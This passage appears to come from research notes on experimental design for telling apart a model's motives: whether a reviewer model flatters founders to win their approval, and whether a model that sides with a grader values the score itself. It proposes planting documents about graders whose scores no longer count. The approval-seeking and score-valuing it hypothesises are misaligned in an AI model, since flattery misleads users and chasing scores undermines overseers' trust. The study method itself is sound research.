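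That would show whose preferences the reviewer follows, but not why. A reviewer could give users what they like out of kindness or to win their approval. To tell these motives apart, the documents would have to describe cases where users praise something that isn't good for them. For example, they could describe founders who thank reviewers for warm reviews but later do worse than founders who received blunt ones. A reviewer that believed this and cared about the founders would have a reason to be blunt, while one that wanted their thanks would still be warm.

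The method doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental approval-seeking either, because both would lead a model to side with the grader in the published tests. To help separate them, researchers could add documents describing a grader whose scores no longer affect training, deployment or anything else. If the model believed this and still followed the grader's taste, it would be more likely that the model values the score itself. But the model might also be acting out of habit, so the researchers would have to change the grader's taste as well and see whether the model followed the new one.
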